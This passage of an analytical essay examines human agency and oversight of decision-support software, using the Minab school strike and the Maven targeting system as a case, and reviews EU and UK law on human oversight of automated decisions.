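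Bode prefers to talk about agency because "control" suggests that one party simply directs the other. For example, an officer might review the first 50 of 500 targets ranked by software. The officer controls the strikes, since none goes ahead without the officer's approval. But the software has influenced which 50 the officer considers, and may have ranked a doubtful target among them or a more urgent one below them. A description of the officer's agency has to include this influence and the earlier choices about which data the ranking would use.

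Military planners often assume that people and machines each have fixed strengths, so that a good team gives each the jobs it does best. Bode cites a long line of criticism of this idea. Giving a machine part of a job changes the work left for the person. For example, someone who used to search for targets now has to stay alert while a machine searches, and people are bad at that.

Bode concludes that agency in such teams is distributed between humans and machines. Bode suggests that armed forces identify where each of their practices lies on the spectrum between human and machine agency, and track whether that position changes. They might accept a large role for machines in processing data but a much smaller one in nominating targets.

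This is a practical proposal that an air force could start on immediately. But a single scale from human to machine measures only how they share the work, not how well either does it. If the officer and the software both rely on a record that lists a school as a naval base, moving the decision towards the officer will not protect the school. The officer needs a more accurate record, or the time and means to question the existing one.

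### Weighing lives against advantage

The law of war's proportionality rule forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. In *Human/Machine(-Learning) Interactions, Human Agency and the International Humanitarian Law Proportionality Standard* (2024), the legal scholar Taylor Woodcock asks whether decision-support software displaces commanders' own reasoning about proportionality.

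Woodcock locates human agency in the practice of legal reasoning. On this account, a commander who signs a recommendation without weighing anything has not exercised that agency, even if the recommendation is right. Software meant to advise whether an attack is proportionate works very differently from a person making that assessment, and Woodcock concludes that it is unfit for that purpose. Software that only supplies intelligence can also shape the commander's reasoning, because its output may be unreliable, biased or hard to explain.

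A commander could reply that staff officers have always supplied estimates. If they estimate that a strike will kill three civilians, someone still has to decide whether that is too many for this target. I think this reply is correct but incomplete. The functions that CSIS describes include ranking weapons for a strike but not judging proportionality, so Woodcock's concern about intelligence applies to Maven more directly than the concern about automated legal advice.

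It is also the relevant concern for Minab. A commander who believed that the building belonged to Iran's navy would have had few or no expected civilian deaths to weigh. Careful legal reasoning done entirely by humans could still have led to the same result.

### The school in Minab

On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a military investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible for the strike. According to the findings, officers at Central Command had created the coordinates using outdated data from the DIA that labelled the school as a military target. The investigators did not yet know whether the agency had newer information, or why nobody had checked.

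The building had once been part of a neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guards' navy. Satellite images show that a fence separated it from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. It later had three public entrances, a sports field, and walls painted blue and pink. The Washington Post found a play area in Google Earth images from as early as 2017. The school also had a website and years of other online activity, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

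In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool, but the tool had no link to the official target database, The Decoder reports, citing the *Los Angeles Times*. Staff later reviewed the building several times without correcting its database entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

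The Decoder also cites a report that the images used for the strike were seven years old. Even images from about 2019 should have shown the fence and the play area, since both were there by 2017. If the report is right, either nobody looked closely at the images or whoever did failed to recognise a school.

Commanders may also have been warned. *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026) cites CNN's sources as saying that senior officers received messages that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". The targets went on a strike list anyway. A later CNN story, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen), reports that two sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war. These sources are anonymous, and the Pentagon has not published its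 own account.

The outdated entry was very probably a cause of the strike. The preliminary investigation, later reporting and the history of the building all support this, and no evidence has emerged for President Trump's early suggestion that Iran itself hit the school. But the strike also required somebody to put the entry on a strike list without checking it, and somebody to approve it.

### What part did the software play?

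The public evidence does not show whether Maven handled this target. The Washington Post reported that, during planning for the war, Maven suggested targets, ranked them by importance and supplied coordinates. Klare (2026) notes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials also said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. Both statements concern the campaign as a whole. A former senior defence official warned the *Post* against assuming that Maven was involved in the school strike, and would have been surprised if the site had not already been on a target list.

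Investigators considered whether AI was to blame. In March, when the findings were still preliminary, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they attributed to a common kind of human mistake. The military has an interest in defending a system it depends on, but the explanation is believable because the same kind of mistake has happened without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA wrongly identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency and military planners assumed that the CIA had checked.

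Targeting software can lead to more mistaken strikes even when it works perfectly, because it lets a force strike more targets. CSIS says that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. If one approved target in every 1,000 is really a school or a clinic, a force that strikes 100 targets a day will hit one about every ten days. At 1,000 targets a day, it will hit about one every day.

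The example assumes that the share of bad entries stays the same, but faster software could in principle leave analysts more time to find them. Three people familiar with the vetting process told the Washington Post that older targets may instead have missed an updated check because of the campaign's speed and scale. But the speed of the strikes cannot be the whole explanation. The United States had been developing targets in Iran for decades and knew when the war would start, so it could have checked the list before the first strike.

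Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the software since the strike, according to *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. These changes suggest that a better display might have prevented the strike, though they don't prove that Maven caused it. Maven still cannot correct the official database, so an analyst may dismiss a flag and leave the same false entry for someone else to encounter later.

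### An error older than the screen

Bode discusses life-cycle models of human control, which include everyone who influences a system, from development and testing through use to later evaluation. This approach suits Minab better than asking only who pressed the last button. Tracing the target's record from the database to the inquiry shows several points at which someone could have changed the outcome or learnt from it.

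| Stage | What reports say happened | What is not public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeping the record | The school stayed in the database as a military site | Who was responsible for updating it |
| Noticing the change | An analyst recorded it in 2019 in a separate tool | Whether anyone else read the note |
| Building the strike list | Officers added old targets despite warnings | Whether Maven suggested or ranked the school |
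| Approving the strike | A commander presumably approved it | Who that was and what they saw |
| Reviewing it afterwards | Investigators submitted a report in April | What the report found |

The view that interfaces define agency is strongest at the approval stage. If the officers saw only a label and a set of coordinates, they could not have told the school from a real naval building, however conscientious they were. But in that case the screen was repeating an existing mistake, and another program that read the same entry would have shown the same label. The officers' organisation also had satellites, analysts and internet access, so they were not limited to what the entry said.

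The reported warnings are even harder for the defining view to explain, because they mean that some commanders knew the intelligence was old and went ahead. A defender of that view could answer that the warnings were about old data, not about a school. If hundreds of entries carried the same message, it would not have distinguished Minab from the rest, just as Flexcube's warning did not distinguish Citibank's mistaken payment from other payments. That may explain why nobody worried about this building, but not why commanders used the list without ordering the check that the warning called for.

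The important point on the relational view is that no one seems to have had all the relevant facts. The analyst knew in 2019 that the building had changed, but could not have known that a missile would hit it in 2026. The commanders knew about the planned strike but, as far as anyone has reported, not about the analyst's note. Hutchins's cockpit stored speeds that its pilots did not have to remember. American intelligence, by contrast, failed to use what one of its members knew. An investigator who tested the analyst, the database and the commanders one at a time could miss the fault, which lay in the missing link between them.

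The relational view is less helpful for understanding the decision to ignore the warnings. If CNN's sources are right, identifiable officers had the authority to order a check, a reason to order one, and a motive not to. Describing their choice as an effect of the whole network would leave out that they could have chosen differently, though it would be accurate in a way, since other people had put them in a hurry.

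The conditioning view explains most of what is known, partly because it can accommodate any list of causes. It can include the old database, the unconnected tool, the optional vetting and the rush to begin without treating any of them as the whole cause. A view this flexible risks having little content, but in this case it implies that an order to re-vet the old targets would probably have saved the school, even if every screen in Central Command had stayed the same.

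### What the military has not released

The military had evidence almost immediately that a missile had struck the school site, a US official told the Associated Press (2026). Central Command received the independent investigation in April but has not released it, and the public still has little more than leaks. By early July nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official told Cohen that the investigation was meant to replace this review, and that the delay arose because failures going back years needed further examination. Another of Cohen's sources said that the військ military could have done both at the same time.

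In a letter of 13 July, senators demanded the full, unredacted investigation (U.S. Senate, 2026). Later that month, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked what procedures analysts have for reporting a doubtful target, and why the school stayed on the list for years after an analyst raised a concern. The investigation was still unpublished in late September. Central Command may also struggle to learn from such cases. The Intercept (2026) reported in August that the command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one.

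Some of the withheld details could change which view fits best. The investigation might show that Maven proposed the school as a target after combining the old entry with newer data that it misread. The software would then have added to the error instead of merely passing it on, and Bode's concern about machines nominating targets would apply directly.

What the approving officer saw matters even more to the dispute about interfaces. If the warning about old intelligence appeared beside the target, the officer had a chance to stop and did not. If the warning stayed in a database the officer never opened, and the officer had neither the time nor the means to look further, the screen did determine what that officer could do. The blame would then belong to the people who had seen the warning and to those who had arranged the work so that the officer would not see it.

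## What do laws on human oversight assume about interfaces?

The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so it would not govern targeting software even in a European army. It does cover much civilian software, including systems that help public authorities judge who is eligible for essential benefits. For these civilian uses, legislators have relied heavily on a person overseeing the system. Their rules differ in what they expect of that person, and most say little about the interface the person uses.

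### What Article 14 asks for

The amended text of Article 14 of the AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers (the companies that develop AI systems) to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". The word "including" implies that the interface is one means of oversight among several.

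The Article then lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of the risk of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a "stop" button or something similar

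Only the last two abilities plainly need controls. The others also depend on information, training and attention, yet the provider must supply the system in a way that makes all five possible. This requirement leans towards the defining view, because it seems to imply that a manufacturer can build understanding into a product. But the provider may leave some measures to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Article 26 also requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Together, the two Articles fit the conditioning view better.

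It is unclear whether the benefits screen complies with Article 14. An officer who sees "high" and clicks "approve" has overridden the software, so the two buttons seem to meet the override requirement. The officer may also correctly interpret the rating as a statistical estimate and still be unable to tell the claimant who fled a violent partner from the one who hid a second income. Article 14's list of requirements doesn't mention finding out more about the claimant, so the office could argue that the missing "ask for documents" button breaks no rule. A regulator could answer that nobody can oversee software "effectively" without some way to discover when it is wrong. The regulator's reading seems better, because otherwise the list would defeat the Article's purpose, but no court has had to choose between them.

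Article 14 requires only that overseers can "remain aware" of automation bias, which may not help much. Similarly, someone who knows that two lines in an optical illusion are the same length still sees one as longer. Researchers removed a biased model's influence on decisions about mental health emergencies by changing the wording of its advice. A provider could make that kind of change, but an office that only has to keep its staff aware of the bias will probably send them on a training course instead.

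The Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people from a distance, for instance by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Two people who look at the same blurred photograph beside the same confidence score may still make the same mistake, as Citibank's three approvers did. EU or national law can also set the requirement aside as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can deprive someone of their liberty.

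Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as benefits and credit scoring. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed this to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legislators cited delays in preparing technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance.

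The Act will apply to a system already in use on those dates only if its design later changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits office that installs its software in 2027 could run it unchanged until that deadline. A bank might keep an old credit-scoring system outside Article 14 as long as it made no significant changes to the design.

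### Decisions "based solely" on automation

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly consented to. People who consent keep the right to have a human intervene, to give their point of view and to contest the decision.

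Article 22 does not mention interfaces. Read literally, it protects a claimant only if no human took part in the decision, so one click by an officer who never looked at the claim would remove that protection. That reading assumes the officer always has agency, regardless of the screen, the queue or the manager.

European data protection authorities tried to close this loophole with guidance, quoted in *Liable, but Not in Control?* (Wagner, 2019). Under it, oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. This moves Article 22 towards the conditioning view.

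In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice dealt with a related loophole. A woman in Germany had failed to get a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave the lender a poor score for her. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it explained its method in general terms but kept the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The lender could not have explained the score because it had never seen the calculation.

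The Court held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led lenders to refuse a consumer loan. The judges reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, people could not get the explanation they are entitled to under the GDPR.

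The judgment comes closer to the relational view than the text of Article 22 does, because whether SCHUFA has made a decision depends on how someone else uses its score. The score is a decision if a lender almost always follows it, but only information if the lender ignores it. Still, the Court placed legal duties on SCHUFA and did not conclude that the decision belonged to the whole arrangement.

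"Draws strongly" is hard to measure. Bank staff who almost always follow the score may be doing so without checking, or they may have studied every file and agreed. The rate at which they follow it is therefore as ambiguous as Claude Code's 97% approval rate.

If an outside company calculates the risk bands for the benefits office and officers refuse almost everyone rated "high", a claimant could argue that the company's rating was the decision. But SCHUFA concerned contracts, so a court would have to extend its reasoning to benefits.

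The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, then rewrote this part of it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone who applies this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling (the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour). Ministers can specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

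The UK Act also lets organisations automate more of their significant decisions if they tell people and allow them to contest the result and ask for human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Of all these rules, the UK test is the closest to the conditioning view, because whether human involvement is "meaningful" can depend on the officer's time, knowledge and authority as well as the screen, though the Act gives little guidance on these factors.

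### Rubber stamps

Wagner uses the term "quasi-automation" for a process that is automated in all but name, with a person who only rubber-stamps the results. In one example, border police use software that combines airline passenger records with other data, such as social media posts, to estimate which passengers are likely to be criminals. Officers can in theory ignore its suggestions, but Wagner argues that in practice they search whomever it picks, partly because the police use each search to check whether the software is targeting the right people. The law treats the search as the officer's own decision and holds the officer liable for it.

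The evidence for this is thin. Wagner relies on conversations with people who know about the system, and on a Frontex figure that border guards take an average of 12 seconds to assess a traveller, which covers travellers in general. The example is still useful because the pressure on the officers comes from the organisation, and a better screen would not relieve it.

Wagner proposes seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation. It is more likely if operators have little time, few qualifications, heavy legal liability and little support with demanding or distressing work, and if they have to adapt to the system rather than the other way round. Operators also need access to all the relevant information and the authority to change decisions, which they should use regularly.

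That last criterion could mislead an inspector who doesn't compare the rate of disagreement with the software's error rate, because even a careful officer will rarely disagree with accurate software. An office might give its officers a quota of overrides to pass the test, and they would have to overturn correct decisions to meet it.

Wagner wants the rules for fully automated decisions to cover quasi-automated ones too. Companies could then no longer avoid those rules by adding a powerless human, and might instead give their staff more time and training. Wagner also objects to laws that make either the person or the machine responsible, and recommends following EU aviation rules, which call for a "just culture" where front-line staff are not punished for mistakes in line with their experience and training, but gross negligence is not tolerated.

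### Abilities that people often lack

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, proposals, official guidance and manuals. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful".

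According to Green, all of these approaches depend on people being able to oversee algorithms, but most research suggests that people cannot do so reliably. Restrictions on "solely" automated decisions have little effect on courts or welfare agencies where an official already makes the final decision. They also give agencies an incentive to add a person with only a nominal role. Giving officials discretion helps only if they can tell when an algorithm is wrong, but in studies people often follow an algorithm's bad advice and reject its good advice.

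The documents that require "meaningful" input do not define the term precisely. Together they suggest that reviewers must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information without depending on its answer. Green argues that policies like these can do harm by making flawed software look safe and letting agencies and vendors shift blame onto junior staff.

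Green's survey includes Allegheny County's child-welfare tool. In its documents, the county promises supervisors "full discretion" over which calls to investigate. Green is sceptical of such promises, but hotline workers did resist many of the faulty scores. Their resistance suggests that the ability to oversee software depends on what else the overseer knows about a case, though it does not refute Green, who is describing what most studies find.

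Green does not want governments to replace human oversight with full automation. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then get public approval. The benefits office would therefore have to test its officers with the software before relying on their oversight. The results might not hold after a software update or job cuts, so the office would have to renew its approval from time to time.

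### What is the person there to do?

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, complain that lawmakers rarely say what they want the human to do. They identify nine possible roles, which could look like this in the benefits office:

| Role | What the officer would do |
| --- | --- |
| Corrective | Catch a wrong rating, or adjust it to the claimant's circumstances |
| Resilience | Take over, or halt refusals, when the software fails |
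| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision |
| Dignitary | Treat the claimant as a person by hearing them out |
| Accountability | Answer for a wrongful refusal |
| Stand-in | Serve as proof that the office has done something about the risks |
| Friction | Slow the process down |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job that software might have replaced |
| Interface | Explain the system to claimants and help them use it |

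The officer needs different things from the screen in different roles. An officer with forty seconds per claim can keep a job and take the blame, but can hardly correct many ratings or hear anyone out. A faster display might help the officer catch mistakes, but it might also undermine a rule meant to slow refusals. In the last role, the officer is effectively the claimant's interface, so a limit on the officer's screen also limits what the claimant can learn.

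Green's evidence counts most against the corrective role. A government could accept that officers seldom improve on the software's accuracy and still want claimants to deal with a person. It would then have to give officers time to listen, which few of these laws require.

Michigan's unemployment agency shows how much a corrective role can matter. Its software, MIDAS, accused people of fraud and sent questionnaires to mailboxes they often did not check. If they did not reply, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of the accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. Reviewers may have seen different kinds of cases, so review may not explain the whole difference. The software also needed improvement, since many accusations were wrong even after review.

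Crootof and colleagues also describe how a poor interface can make the accountable person a scapegoat. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with another ship and ten sailors died. The captain had switched an unreliable new navigation system to manual, without knowing that this removed safeguards and allowed the crew to transfer the steering by accident. The display showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the system. Under a rule like Article 14, despite its faults, an investigator would at least have to consider the type size.

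### Does the law put agency in the wrong place?

Crootof and colleagues warn lawmakers that a human and a machine together are "more than the sum of their parts". Mbioh (2025) goes further in *Beyond possessive agency*, arguing that EU and UK law misunderstands agency. In Mbioh's view, the GDPR, the AI Act and the main online platform laws all treat agency as something individuals possess, and software as an outside tool like a hammer.

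Consent under the GDPR presupposes a person with a will of their own. Mbioh thinks even the rules against manipulation support this view of people, since a ban on subliminal messages protects an agency that the law assumes they already have. Special rules for children treat them as exceptions until they develop that agency.

Mbioh's examples are people who watch videos on YouTube and TikTok. These platforms learn from billions of actions, and Mbioh says the gap between their predictions and what users do is now negligible. Drawing on Barad, Mbioh concludes that the choice of the next video arises between the user and the platform and belongs to neither. Mbioh therefore argues that the law should turn from protecting individual agency to governing the relations that produce it.

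Accurate prediction is weak evidence for this conclusion. A waiter can correctly guess a regular customer's order without having any part in the choice. Platforms influence viewers as well as predicting what they will do, but the conditioning view allows for influence. A benefits officer's position also differs from a viewer's, because the officer has rules to apply and may have to defend the decision on appeal.

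One practical argument for keeping individuals in the law is that someone must be able to claim a right, or have others claim it for them, and someone must be able to carry out a duty and face a penalty for failing to. If the office owes a claimant a month's rent, a court has to be able to say who must pay whom.

This case does not require the self-contained agency that Mbioh criticises, because the law can assign rights and duties without assuming that their holders decide alone. A newborn baby can inherit a house, for example, and a company can owe a debt. The Court of Justice likewise treated SCHUFA's score as a decision because lenders relied heavily on it.

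Mbioh's criticism applies better to remedies. A right to opt out of personalised recommendations does little for someone whose habits those recommendations have already shaped. A duty on the platform to change how it recommends videos might do more, and it would make an identifiable party responsible.

### The people decided about

Article 14 aims to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, but the abilities it lists are all ones the overseer should have. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* finds a similar emphasis in research on human oversight, where researchers usually ask whether a judge, doctor or caseworker still exercises sound judgement. It argues that they should also ask whether the person affected can understand, question and reshape the decision.

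Other parts of the law do more for the person affected by a decision. Article 22 of the GDPR gives them safeguards, and Article 86 of the AI Act entitles them to an explanation of the AI's role in certain high-risk decisions. But these rights help only after others have settled the categories, so a claimant can contest a refusal but has no obvious way to contest the choice to treat frequent moves as a warning sign.

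*Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* tested how people judge different decision-makers, using the example of software that Amsterdam proposed for finding illegal holiday rentals. The researchers interviewed 21 holiday rental hosts, then showed 223 participants a scenario in which the city used either the software alone or the software with a person. The scenarios also varied the kind of model and whether its data were public.

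Participants rated the person and software together as more capable and benevolent than software alone, and perhaps as having more integrity. Participants who thought the decision-maker was capable and honest also tended to think the process was fair. Two earlier studies found no significant difference in perceived fairness between the two arrangements, so the benefit of adding a person may depend on the setting.

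These are reactions to a description, and a refusal letter also gives claimants only a description. A claimant who reads "an officer has reviewed your case" cannot tell whether the review took forty seconds or an hour. Claimants might therefore trust a token reviewer as much as a careful one, so their approval is poor evidence that oversight works.

### Inspecting the benefits office

A regulator who believed that interfaces define human agency would first check whether the officer's screen has a control for each of the officer's legal powers. The regulator would find none for the right to ask for documents. The next step would be to select claims that look the same on the screen and check whether their files differ.

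*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) offers more detailed requirements. It focuses on temporary interventions, which change what an automated process does for a while or in one case and then let it resume. Article 14's "stop" button is blunter, and people avoid such buttons if restarting the system is slow or costly. People can also forget to switch a system back on. For example, some lorry drivers turn off automatic braking near motorway entrances, where cars cutting in front trigger it, and then leave it off. Herrmann suggests a button that suspends automatic braking for a set time.

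Herrmann's simplest intervention in individual cases is to postpone a decision until new information arrives or a deadline passes. The "ask for documents" button would do this. More demanding interventions would let the officer correct the data behind a rating, see how the rating changes if the software ignores the four house moves, or change how it treats similar claims in future.

Herrmann would have the regulator check that the interface gives officers the information they need to decide whether to intervene, and shows when an intervention begins and ends. The controls should be quick to reach, and officers should be able to undo what they have done. The system should also record each intervention, preferably with the officer's reasons. If officers keep correcting the ratings of people in refuges, the office should have the software changed.

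Herrmann acknowledges that no empirical studies have derived such requirements, and has found only single features that meet them, such as a heating system's "party mode", but no complete interface. A screen could meet every requirement without making anyone safer, just as writing their own rules left Yan's participants less protected. Officers who can change data could also use that power to favour people they like, which is a good reason to record their explanations.

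On the conditioning view, the regulator would also ask for the staff rota, the performance targets and the training records, and find out what happened to officers who often overrode the software. Herrmann's paper supports this too, arguing that many employees will dare to reject an AI's result only if their organisation protects them. If officers overrode far fewer ratings on busy days than on quieter days with similar claims, the regulator would have good reason to limit the caseload, even if the screen was excellent.

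A regulator who held the relational view would test officers and software together. One way is to add old claims with known answers to the normal queue, give some of them deliberately wrong ratings, and count how many of those wrong ratings the officers catch. The test needs enough wrong ratings to estimate the catch rate precisely. If officers catch 5 of 20, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 49%, while catching 50 of 200 narrows the range to about 19% to 32%. The office would also have to stop the planted claims before they affected any payments.

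The same regulator would trace the data back to the housing register and the company that calculates the ratings. At each step, it would ask who has to correct a mistake and who has to explain it, since SCHUFA could have explained the woman's score when she asked but did not think it had to.

A regulator could carry out all three inspections without speaking to a claimant. Just a few phone calls to people whose claims the office had refused would show whether the letters they received mentioned the software and whether anyone answered when they called to ask about it.
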